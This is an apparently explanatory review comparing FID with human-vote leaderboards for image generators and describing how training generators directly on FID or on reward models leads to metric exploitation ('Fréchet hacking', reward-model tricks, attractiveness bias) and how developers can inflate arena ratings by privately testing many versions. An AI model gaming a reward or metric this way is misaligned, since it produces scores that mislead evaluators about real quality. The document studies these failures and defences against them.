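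If FID instead put the three models in a random order at each scale, the correlation would average exactly −0.9. So this experiment could produce almost the same result whether a measure ranked models perfectly or at random. The finding is good evidence that FID and people disagree about guidance, at least for these models, but weak evidence about anything else.

The nine settings are also closely related. Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 is a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so only two of the three models were trained separately.

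Kirstain and colleagues also appear to have used too few images. They applied FID to the same images that people had ranked, which suggests only 100 per setting, and a reliable FID needs far more. But small samples tend to favour less varied generators, and strong guidance reduces variety, so this bias would probably have made the correlation less negative.

A separate analysis in *Pick-a-Pic* is much larger but provides no evidence about FID. Kirstain and colleagues computed Elo ratings from about 14,000 votes by the website's users on images from 45 settings (four models at various guidance scales). They then replaced the users' votes with the predictions of automatic scores and compared the resulting ratings. The correlation with the users' ratings was 0.790 for PickScore, a network they had trained on votes from the same website, and 0.313 for CLIP, which measures how well an image matches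 its prompt. They left out FID because it needs real reference images, and there are none for these users' prompts.

### Agreement on different models

Two other studies compared models that differ in more than their guidance scale. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu et al., 2023) compared six text-to-image models on 100 prompts written by real users. Each model generated ten images per prompt. For each prompt, the researchers themselves picked each model's best image and ranked the resulting six. They computed FID from 30,000 images generated for MS-COCO captions, except for DALL-E 2, whose FID they took from earlier work.

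| Model | Comparisons won with people | FID on MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Openjourney | 507 | 20.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 463 | 18.8 |
| DALL-E 2 | 390 | 10.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 362 | 17.9 |
| Versatile Diffusion | 340 | 18.4 |
| CogView 2 | 74 | 26.2 |

The rank correlation between the human-vote and FID rankings is 0.09, or practically none. Both methods rank CogView 2 last, and the correlation among the other five models is −0.6. But with six models, a 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.8, so the data are consistent with either a useless measure or a fairly good one.

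The comparison was also unfair to FID in several ways. The images people judged were made from different prompts than the images used to compute FID. For the FID images, Xu and colleagues tried guidance scales from 1.5 to 5 and kept the best. Picking the best of ten images also hides how often a model fails, whereas failed images affect the FID score.

Changing the prompts alone can reduce how well even a well-matched score agrees with human rankings. ImageReward, the automatic score that Xu and colleagues trained on human rankings, ranked the six models exactly as people did when it used the users' prompts. On MS-COCO captions, its rank correlation with the same human ranking fell to 0.77.

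*Do I look like a "cat.n.01" to you?* (Moskvoretskii, Lobanova and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven image generators and a Wikimedia Commons image search on illustrating 3,370 concepts from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy (a husky is a working dog, for example). Four people with training in computational linguistics compared 3,370 pairs of images, and a Bradley–Terry model turned their choices into ratings.

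The paper gives no correlation between these ratings and FID, but its tables allow a rough one. The ratings below are averages over the eight groups of concepts, for prompts that included a definition:

| Generator | Average human rating | FID |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 1084 | 68 |
| Playground v2 | 1054 | 71 |
| PixArt-Sigma | 1043 | 73 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 1032 | 63 |
| Kandinsky 3 | 1011 | 64 |
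| SDXL Turbo | 1010 | 89 |
| Hunyuan-DiT | 998 | 67 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 989 | 63 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 987 | 62 |
| Openjourney | 916 | 68 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 904 | 59 |

The rank correlation is about −0.56, where +1 again means perfect agreement. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has the best FID and the worst human rating, 180 points behind FLUX. It also ranks last of the 165 models on Artificial Analysis' board, so its low rating is not peculiar to the four judges. However, with eleven generators, the overall correlation just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

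The reference set is probably a large part of the problem. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used the images returned by the Wikimedia Commons search. They point out that FID here measures closeness to those search results, not whether an image shows the right concept. Human judges rated the search results below nine of the eleven generators. The search also found only 1,790 different images, fewer than the 2,048 features that FID uses.

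The Inception Score, which needs no reference images, has a rank correlation of about +0.5 with the human ratings. This suggests that the Inception network wasn't the only cause of FID's failure here, but eleven generators are too few to conclude that the Inception Score is the better measure.

Some evidence also favours FID. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that FLUX, the generator people liked best, had the best FID in six of the eight groups taken separately. But those figures look unreliable. FLUX scores 115 in one group, where the other ten generators all score between 218 and 230, and scores worse than all of them in another, so some of its values may be in the wrong columns.

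### Preferred and rejected images from one model

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, tested FID against 25,205 choices they had collected from 2,659 users of a chat channel, where a bot running Stable Diffusion usually offered four images per prompt. They drew 10,000 images that users had chosen and 10,000 that users had passed over, and computed an FID for each group.

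Most of the users' prompts had no corresponding photograph, so Wu and colleagues made a reference set. They sampled 10,000 of the prompts and searched LAION, a huge collection of web images, for the closest match to each. The preferred images had an FID of 38.2, and the rejected images' FID was not significantly different. The Inception Scores were nearly identical too, at 16.27 and 16.23.

FID thus did not detect what made people choose one image over another. But this was a hard test, because all the images came from Stable Diffusion and both groups covered the same kinds of prompt. When other people tried to guess which image a user had chosen, they were right 42.0% of the time, compared with 26.1% for random guessing. If the choices are that hard to predict, the average features of the two groups may hardly differ. The experiment also did not compare different models, so it does not show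 whether FID would rank them correctly.

### What voters don't see

The best argument for FID is that votes on single images seldom reveal a lack of diversity, such as that of the generator of perfect sevens. Artificial Analysis generates one image per prompt, always with the same random seed if the model accepts one, so evaluators never see how much a model's images vary for the same prompt. Arena's voters can repeat a prompt, but the website selects new models after each vote, so they rarely see that variation either.

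People can judge diversity if they see enough images. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, built an arena in which voters saw up to four images from each of two models. The prompts asked for the faces of people in 151 occupations, in English or German. After each comparison, participants voted separately on bias, image quality and how well the images matched the prompt. The vote on bias concerned how the images represented gender and ethnicity. Here are the Bradley–Terry ratings for two of these questions:

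| Model | Bias (higher is better) | Image quality |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 1114 | 868 |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 1024 | 1042 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 1010 | 971 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 952 | 1176 |
| Playground v2.5 | 900 | 943 |

The same voters ranked the models very differently depending on the question. DALL-E 3 came first for bias and last for image quality, where FLUX.1-dev led it by 308 points. With that gap, FLUX.1-dev would win about 85% of their direct comparisons.

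Klassert and colleagues used the clean-fid program to compute FID against FFHQ, a collection of face photographs. DALL-E 3 had the best score, 77.3, and FLUX.1-dev was third with 81.0. The researchers conclude that FID may not capture what people value in an image, which is fair with regard to image quality.

But DALL-E 3, which voters ranked first for bias, also had the best FID. It had the most varied faces by an automatic count, too. For English prompts, an image classifier labelled 43% of its faces as white, compared with 68% to 91% for the other models. Klassert and colleagues didn't test whether this variety improved its FID, and there is reason to doubt it. DALL-E 3's lead over the second-best FID was only about one point, and Inception features represent faces poorly.

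The study is also small, with five models and 459 comparisons. The large gap in image quality is unlikely to be due to chance if the votes were independent. But the researchers collected no personal information about the voters, so a few people could have cast many of the votes.

### Who votes, and on which prompts

People often disagree about images. In the ImageReward study, two researchers agreed on the better image 71.2% of the time on average, and two trained annotators 65.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Random disagreement averages out over thousands of votes and only widens the confidence intervals, but systematic differences between groups of voters remain, and leaderboard intervals don't include them.

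The choice of prompts can also change how models rank. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium rated 103 points above DALL-E 3 for image quality on portraits of people in various occupations, but it rates 56 points below DALL-E 3 on Artificial Analysis, which uses a broad mixture of prompts. Recraft V3 rates 92 points above DALL-E 3 on Artificial Analysis but ranks two places below it in Arena's art category.

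A model's rating can change a lot even within one arena. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, the newly added HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 was level with GPT Image 1.5 for second place and 10 points ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2. On the later version it was 28th, 85 points behind GPT Image 1.5 and 104 behind Nano Banana 2. Its rating fell relative to both models, so the arrival of stronger competitors can't explain the change.

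The company gives no specific reason for the drop. According to the earlier page, the ratings were based on votes by users, while the current method uses screened evaluators and a regularly changing set of prompts. The change in evaluators or the changing prompts could have caused the drop, and so could an early rating based on too few votes. FID avoids this problem because the same program, given the same images and reference set, produces the same score years later.

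People's taste for vivid images is harder to deal with because it's a real preference, not a mistake. It should presumably count when the images are for posters, but a researcher who needs realistic street scenes doesn't want colours brighter than a camera would record.

For its chatbot ratings, Arena adds measures of style to the regression to estimate the effect of style on votes separately from each model's strength. The same method could work for the saturation or contrast of images. But it would only remove the effects of the features it measures, and voters may have good reasons for preferring a colourful picture when the prompt asks for one.

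### Choosing a better reference set

MS-COCO captions describe scenes such as a man riding a moped or a woman cutting a cake. Pick-a-Pic users asked for images such as a panda as a mad scientist or a giant squid towering over the Earth. Kirstain and colleagues argue that people mainly use these generators for fiction, which can't be photographed. Excellent oil paintings don't improve a model's FID on MS-COCO, and its FID gets worse if its photographs look slightly painterly.

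A more suitable reference set would help, but it wouldn't remove every disagreement between FID and human votes. In the experiment with nine settings, both the captions and the reference images came from MS-COCO, so resemblance to those photographs was a reasonable goal. People still ranked the settings in nearly the opposite order from FID.

FID doesn't measure whether each image matches its prompt, even with a perfect reference set. Suppose half the prompts ask for a black dog and half for a white one, and a generator always produces the wrong colour. The generated set still contains equal numbers of black and white dogs, so its mean and covariance are correct and the FID is near zero. Wu and colleagues chose reference images to match the prompts but then pooled them all, so shuffling the prompts among the generated images would not have changed the FID.

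A Fréchet distance conditioned on the prompt fixes this by comparing real and generated images separately for each prompt c, then averaging the distances:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[|\mu_{r|c} - \mu_{g|c}|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_{r|c} + \Sigma_{g|c} - 2(\Sigma_{r|c}\Sigma_{g|c})^{1/2}\big)\Big]$$

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features for one prompt. If brightness is +1 for a white dog and −1 for a black one, the generator that swaps them is off by 2 on every prompt, so its conditional distance is 4.

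This version is also more sensitive to a lack of variety within each prompt. Suppose a feature has a total variance of 1 in the real images, of which 0.75 comes from differences between prompts and 0.25 from differences between images for the same prompt. A generator that produces just one image per prompt may match the variance between prompts, but it has no variance within a prompt. Its total variance is then 0.75, and the ordinary Fréchet distance is (1 − √0.75)², or 0.018. The conditional distance is (0.5 − 0)², or 0.25, which is 14 times as large.

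The difficulty is estimating a mean and covariance for every prompt, when most datasets have only one real image for each caption. A common simplification is to turn the prompts into features too, and to treat text and image features as jointly Gaussian. The conditional mean is then a linear function of the prompt's features, and the conditional covariance is the same for all prompts:

$$\Sigma_{r|c} = \Sigma_{rr} - \Sigma_{rc}\,\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{cr}$$

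Σcc is the covariance of the prompt features, and Σrc describes how the real image features vary with them. A corresponding matrix describes this relationship for the generated images. All the prompts contribute to these estimates, so one image per prompt is enough. However, the Gaussian assumption must now hold for the prompt features as well as the image features.

None of the studies cited here that compared FID with votes used such a distance, so they don't show how much of the disagreement it would remove. It should help where voters reject images that don't match the prompt. It would probably not help where voters prefer vivid images, because a vivid picture of the right dog still differs from an ordinary photograph of one.

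## What happens when generators are trained to score well

In most of the comparisons so far, developers trained generators on an objective other than the measure later used to score them. In 2026, several groups trained generators directly on the Fréchet distance or on predictions of human votes. The scores improved a great deal, in one case well past the FID of real photographs, but the images didn't always improve.

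### Why a measure can fail once it becomes the target

Among the generators people have built, those with a lower FID may usually make better images. That relationship may not hold for a generator trained to minimise FID, because training changes the generator in whatever way lowers FID most, whether or not the images improve. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable when people use it as a target.

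FID leaves a lot of room for a generator to improve its score without improving its images. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers, which Inception reduces to 2,048 features, and FID keeps only the means and covariances of those features. Many different changes to the pixels therefore have the same effect on the score. Some make the object more recognisable, while others add an ugly pattern that happens to shift the features in a way that lowers FID. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues lowered FID by two thirds just by choosing among finished images, and training can also change the images themselves.

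Early gains in score often reflect better images, because a poor generator has obvious faults that worsen both. Once those faults are gone, further gains are more likely to come from changes that improve the score but not the images.

### Making the Fréchet distance trainable

The Fréchet formula is differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change in each generated image would affect the distance. Training a generator on this distance is difficult because a reliable FID needs about 50,000 images, whereas one training step typically handles around a thousand. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on the FID of each batch of 1,024 images, and its FID worsened from 3.31 to 3.84.

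Their solution was to estimate the distance from many batches but adjust the generator using only the newest one. They keep a running estimate of the mean μ and of M, the average product of each pair of features:

$$\mu \leftarrow \beta\mu + (1-\beta)\,\mu_{batch}, \qquad M \leftarrow \beta M + (1-\beta)\,M_{batch}, \qquad \Sigma_g = M - \mu\mu^\top$$

With β = 0.999, each new batch contributes 0.1% of the estimate. One training step works as follows:

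1. Generate 1,024 images and compute their features.
2. Update μ and M.
3. Compute the Fréchet distance to the real images, whose mean and covariance stay fixed.
4. Adjust the generator to reduce that distance, treating the contribution of all earlier batches as a constant.

The first generator tested, pMF-B, produces an ImageNet picture in a single step. Its FID fell from 3.31 to 0.81. Larger generators, trained for longer, reached 0.72.

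Another version of the method stored the features of the most recent images instead of using running averages. The FID was 0.89 with 50,000 stored images but 1.22 with 500,000, because the oldest features came from a generator that had since changed.

Erbach, Narnhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate in the Right Order*, found another way to train on FID. They reward each image according to how much the FID would fall if the generator produced slightly more images like it. For a single feature z whose mean is already correct, their formula reduces to

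$$r(z) = \Big(\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_g} - 1\Big)\Big((z-\mu_g)^2 - \sigma_g^2\Big)$$

If the generated images vary too little, σr/σg is above 1, and images far from the average receive a positive reward. If they vary too much, images close to the average receive a positive reward instead. The same image can therefore receive a different reward later in training.

Erbach and colleagues used this reward to train a small network that decides the order in which the generator fills in the parts of an image. They left the generator unchanged. This lowered FID from 4.09 to 2.78, and to 2.70 when the network could also erase parts and have them redrawn. Since the unchanged generator still draws every part, this method is probably less able to exploit Inception's weaknesses than one that changes the generator.

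### A better FID than real photographs

Yang and colleagues also scored 50,000 real photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which is separate from the training set. The photographs had an FID of 1.68, more than twice the best generators' 0.72.

The best generators score lower than the validation photographs because they match the means and covariances of the training set, which was the reference set, almost exactly. The validation photographs are a different sample with slightly different statistics. The lower scores therefore don't mean that the generated images look more real than photographs. Part of the photographs' score of 1.68 is sampling bias, which Chen and colleagues put at about 0.63 for 50,000 images. If the same bias applies here, the corrected scores are roughly 1.05 for the photographs and 0.1 for the best generators.

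Other generators had passed this point without training on FID directly. BAR-L, an autoregressive model, had an FID of 1.01 in the same evaluation. But developers had been choosing designs and settings by FID for years, so these generators had also been selected, to some extent, for scoring well.

### Results with different feature networks

Yang and colleagues wanted a measure that depends less on one network, so they defined the normalised Fréchet distance ratio, or FDr. For a feature network φ, it is

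$$\mathrm{FDr}_\varphi = \frac{FD_\varphi(\text{generated},\ \text{training})}{FD_\varphi(\text{validation},\ \text{training})}$$

The validation photographs score 1 by definition. A generator that scores 2 is twice as far from the training images as the validation photographs are. Distances have very different scales in different networks, but dividing by the validation distance makes them comparable, so one can average the ratios. Yang and colleagues average over six networks: Inception, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and SigLIP. SigLIP learned to match images with captions, much as CLIP did. Below, FDr without a named network means this average.

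They then trained copies of pMF-B on Fréchet distances from different networks. Lower is better in every column:

| Trained on features from | FID | FDr, CLIP only | FDr, six networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Fréchet training | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
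| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The copy trained on SigLIP is much worse than the generator it started from by FID, which rose from 3.31 to 7.71, but much better by FDr, which fell from 13.70 to 5.85.

Some of the improvement in FDr is automatic, because SigLIP is one of the six networks it averages. Without SigLIP, the average over the other five still falls from 10.2 to 6.3. The CLIP column is a useful check because none of these copies trained on CLIP. SigLIP training may still have an advantage there, since CLIP and SigLIP learned very similar tasks. MAE learned a quite different task, but training on it also lowered the CLIP ratio much more than training on Inception did.

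Training on SigLIP, Inception and MAE together avoided the conflict with FID, giving an FID of 0.94 and the lowest FDr in the table.

FID and FDr disagree more sharply on a second generator, JiT-L. It normally needs 50 steps per image and has an FID of 2.59 and an FDr of 10.73. Yang and colleagues used Fréchet training to make it generate an image in one step. With training on Inception alone, FID fell to 0.77 but FDr rose to 12.86. Using fewer steps can't fully explain the rise, because training on the three networks together gave a one-step generator with an FID of 0.85 and an FDr of 3.29.

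FDr still compares only means and covariances, and networks with large ratios dominate its average. For pMF-B before Fréchet training, SigLIP and CLIP account for about two thirds of the total. Yang and colleagues don't regard FDr as a replacement for human judgement.

### Forcing the scores up

Yang and colleagues also tested how far they could push Inception-based scores by training pMF-B to optimise them with a learning rate 100 times the usual one. Its Inception Score reached 660, compared with 232 for the real validation photographs, and its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09. But the images had obvious artifacts and unnatural colours, and FDr rose from 13.70 to 50.66.

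Nobody would train a generator this way by accident, but the test shows that a generator can improve on both classic scores while its images become plainly worse. Yang and colleagues say they repeatedly saw similar cases in early experiments, where poor images had FIDs between 0.9 and 2.1.

### What human voters preferred

Yang and colleagues tested whether people also saw an improvement by showing them two grids of nine images from the same ImageNet class and asking which grid had the higher visual fidelity. Voters could declare a tie, which counted as half a win for each side. Seventeen people cast 2,929 valid votes.

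Voters preferred the generators with Fréchet training to the original versions in all three families tested. The best of the generators, a larger version of pMF, still lost to real validation photographs in a separate comparison. Its FID was 0.77, less than half that of the photographs, but its FDr of 1.89 correctly ranked it behind them.

This is good evidence that Fréchet training can improve images, though 17 voters is a small group. But all the trained generators in the study had used SigLIP, Inception and MAE together, so voters never compared a generator trained on Inception alone with one trained on SigLIP alone. Yang and colleagues say that the copy of pMF-B with the lowest FID doesn't produce the best images, and that copies trained on newer networks draw objects with better structure. They base this on their own inspection of samples, not on the votes.

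### Better networks can fail too

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, tested whether a better feature network would solve the problem, using DINOv2, which Stein and colleagues had recommended. They trained a generator using only DINOv2 features and measured how far its images were from real ones, on a scale where validation photographs score 1. The distance fell from 1.81 to 1.01, so by this measure the generated images were practically as good as photographs.

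Feng and colleagues found a generated lizard hard to tell from a real one, but a generated typewriter still had an implausible arrangement of keys. They had trained the generator using MMD with a Gaussian kernel, which can detect differences beyond the mean and covariance, so FID's Gaussian assumption can't explain the typewriter's faults. Those faults apparently had too little effect on DINOv2's features.

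They responded by training on ten networks at once and repeatedly raising the weight of whichever network's score was hardest to improve. They evaluated the result with a different type of distance, averaged over 14 networks, on which real photographs again score 1. Their generator scored 1.30, compared with 2.05 for the best generator of Yang and colleagues. PickScore, which predicts human votes, rated it higher in 71.2% of matched comparisons. PickScore is also automatic, but the training hadn't used it.

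### An opponent that keeps learning

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this problem "Fréchet hacking" in *AdvFD*. In their simplest demonstration, they left pMF-B unchanged and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its images. The pattern was clearly visible, yet it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

The problem also appeared in ordinary Fréchet training. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000 of one run on Inception features, the FDr for Inception fell by 29.4% while the FDr for CLIP rose by 8.5%, so someone watching only FID would have kept training.

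Gao and colleagues think the problem is that the feature networks never change, so a flaw that they miss at the start remains safe for the generator throughout training. Their method, AdvFD, keeps the fixed networks but adds one that learns. Training alternates between two steps:

- The generator changes to reduce the Fréchet distances, including the distance measured with the new network's features.
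- The new network changes its features to make the distance between real and generated images as large as possible.

Like a GAN's discriminator, the new network is trained against the generator. It produces features, which the usual Fréchet formula compares across whole sets of images, whereas a discriminator scores each image.

The network could increase the Fréchet distance just by making its features larger, which reveals no new difference between the images. Doubling every feature quadruples the distance. Gao and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the features so that those of the real images always have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations. Without this step, FID rose to 10.69 in one experiment.

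The table compares AdvFD with Fréchet training on the three fixed networks alone. The last column averages FDr over ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, which neither method used for training:

| Generator | Method | FID | FDr, six networks | FDr, three unused networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | Fixed networks | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| JiT-B | AdvFD | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |
| JiT-L | Fixed networks | 0.77 | 3.24 | 5.46 |
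| JiT-L | AdvFD | 0.73 | 2.01 | 3.20 |
| pMF-H | Fixed networks | 0.77 | 1.89 | 2.69 |
| pMF-H | AdvFD | 0.74 | 1.74 | 2.50 |

The improvement on the unused networks matters most because training did not directly reward the generator for exploiting their weaknesses. This improvement is large for both JiT generators but small for pMF-H, which was already the best of the three.

The learning network worked best when it started as a copy of Inception, even though Inception is the easiest network to exploit when it stays fixed. Adding the same copy without letting it learn made all three scores worse. This supports the view that a fixed opponent is the problem, whatever network it uses.

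A discriminator that keeps training can also lose its ability to detect old flaws, as happened in the toy experiment of Olsson and colleagues. AdvFD's fixed networks should offer some protection, since they continue to penalise the flaws they can detect.

### Selecting generators by skill rating

Generators can also be trained to score well on skill rating. A GAN's generator already trains to fool its own discriminator, so its win rate against that discriminator is nearly its training objective.

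Costa and colleagues used skill rating as the fitness function, the score that decides which networks survive to the next round of evolution. Rating was of some use as a target on house numbers, where selecting by it led to a better final FID than random search but a worse one than selecting by FID.

Changing the fitness function also changed how the method selected discriminators, from using their training loss to using their ratings, so either change could have raised the FID. For house numbers, Costa and colleagues computed FID with an Inception network trained on that dataset, so the values aren't comparable with ordinary FIDs. On the simpler MNIST digits, both versions of the method reached similar FIDs.

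In the runs on house numbers, skill ratings rose clearly when they were the target and less when FID was the target. Ratings from separate populations aren't comparable, since a generator's rating can rise because it has improved or because the discriminators around it have become worse. These results therefore don't show that each version did best on its own target.

Costa and colleagues suggested adding matches against the best networks from earlier rounds to give the ratings a more stable basis, but left this for later work. The study used no human raters, so it can't show whether selecting by rating produced images that exploited the discriminators.

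### Training on human votes

People can't vote on every image during training, so developers first train a network, called a reward model, to predict the votes. They then train the generator to make images that the reward model predicts people will vote for. This adds a second proxy, since the reward model only approximates the votes, which only partly reflect quality.

Ban, Hsu and colleagues work for the company that runs Arena. For *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), they trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from the website, covering more than 100 image generators. When they trained FLUX.2-dev on this reward alone, the reward kept rising, but the actual quality of the images soon levelled off and then fell. The same happened with PickScore as the reward.

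Generators trained to score well on a reward model can exploit it in several ways. Some reward models led generators to add unrequested garbled text. Images also became more photorealistic, even when the prompt specified a cartoon.

Ban and colleagues therefore added two checklists for each prompt, one for things the image should contain and one for things it shouldn't. They also used detectors for known tricks. If a detector finds a trick, the image loses any positive reward for predicted votes, but an image gets no extra reward for avoiding tricks.

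With the full method, FLUX.2-dev's rating on Arena rose 69 points, from 1133 ± 14 to 1202 ± 13, which means the new version would win about 60% of direct comparisons with the old one. Ideogram-4 gained 20 points, enough to win about 53%.

These are votes by real people on new images, so they are better evidence than a higher predicted reward. But the reward model was trained on votes from the same website, so it may have learned tastes peculiar to that site's visitors. Votes from a different group, on different prompts, would be a stronger test.

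### Attractive faces

Even a perfect prediction of votes would include people's biases. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that all the images came from an AI model, though half were real photographs. Participants then rated how attractive each face was.

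Participants tended to rank more attractive faces higher, even among the real photographs. They did this whether they were instructed to rank by image fidelity or by aesthetic preference, though the effect was weaker for fidelity.

Mannering and colleagues then used these rankings to simulate Elo ratings. When attractive generated faces competed against less attractive real ones, the generated faces led by about 124 Elo points, equivalent to winning 67% of matches. When more attractive real faces competed against less attractive generated ones, the real faces led by only about 12. The two leads are hard to compare directly because the average difference in attractiveness was 33.8 points out of 100 in the first test and only 9.8 in the second. Both tests also used only faces, while an arena's prompts cover many subjects, so the effect on a whole leaderboard should be much smaller.

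Reward models have learned the same bias. In another experiment, Mannering and colleagues edited 40 attributes of faces one at a time. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score in four of the five reward models they tested.

Optimizing an image for a reward model's score can override the user's request. In one experiment, the generator PixArt-α was prompted for "a photo of an unattractive face", and its starting noise was then adjusted to increase the score from HPSv2.1, a reward model that is supposed to take the prompt into account. The score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. But predicted attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87, so the image moved away from the prompt.

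According to Mannering and colleagues, most open-weight models on Arena's image board have had some kind of training on human preferences. Training on votes may lead a model to produce attractive faces that win votes without its developer aiming for that, so this training doesn't show that developers intended it.

### Submitting many versions

Developers can also improve an arena rating without further training, by testing several versions and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents this practice on Chatbot Arena, where a small group of companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, could test models privately. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. In experiments on the real website, testing multiple versions also raised the best score, even when the versions were identical or nearly identical.

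The study also found that the arena showed closed models more often than open ones, which gave the closed models' developers more data on voters' preferences. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) quotes the study's conclusion that such policies lead to "overfitting to Arena-specific dynamics".

These findings concern chatbots and don't establish that developers of image generators do the same. The statistical effect would apply to any arena, but chance alone would produce a much smaller gain once there are enough votes. With 1,000 votes each, the highest-rated of ten identical image generators would be overrated by about 17 points on average. A gain of 100 points would require far fewer votes or versions that differ in their appeal to voters.
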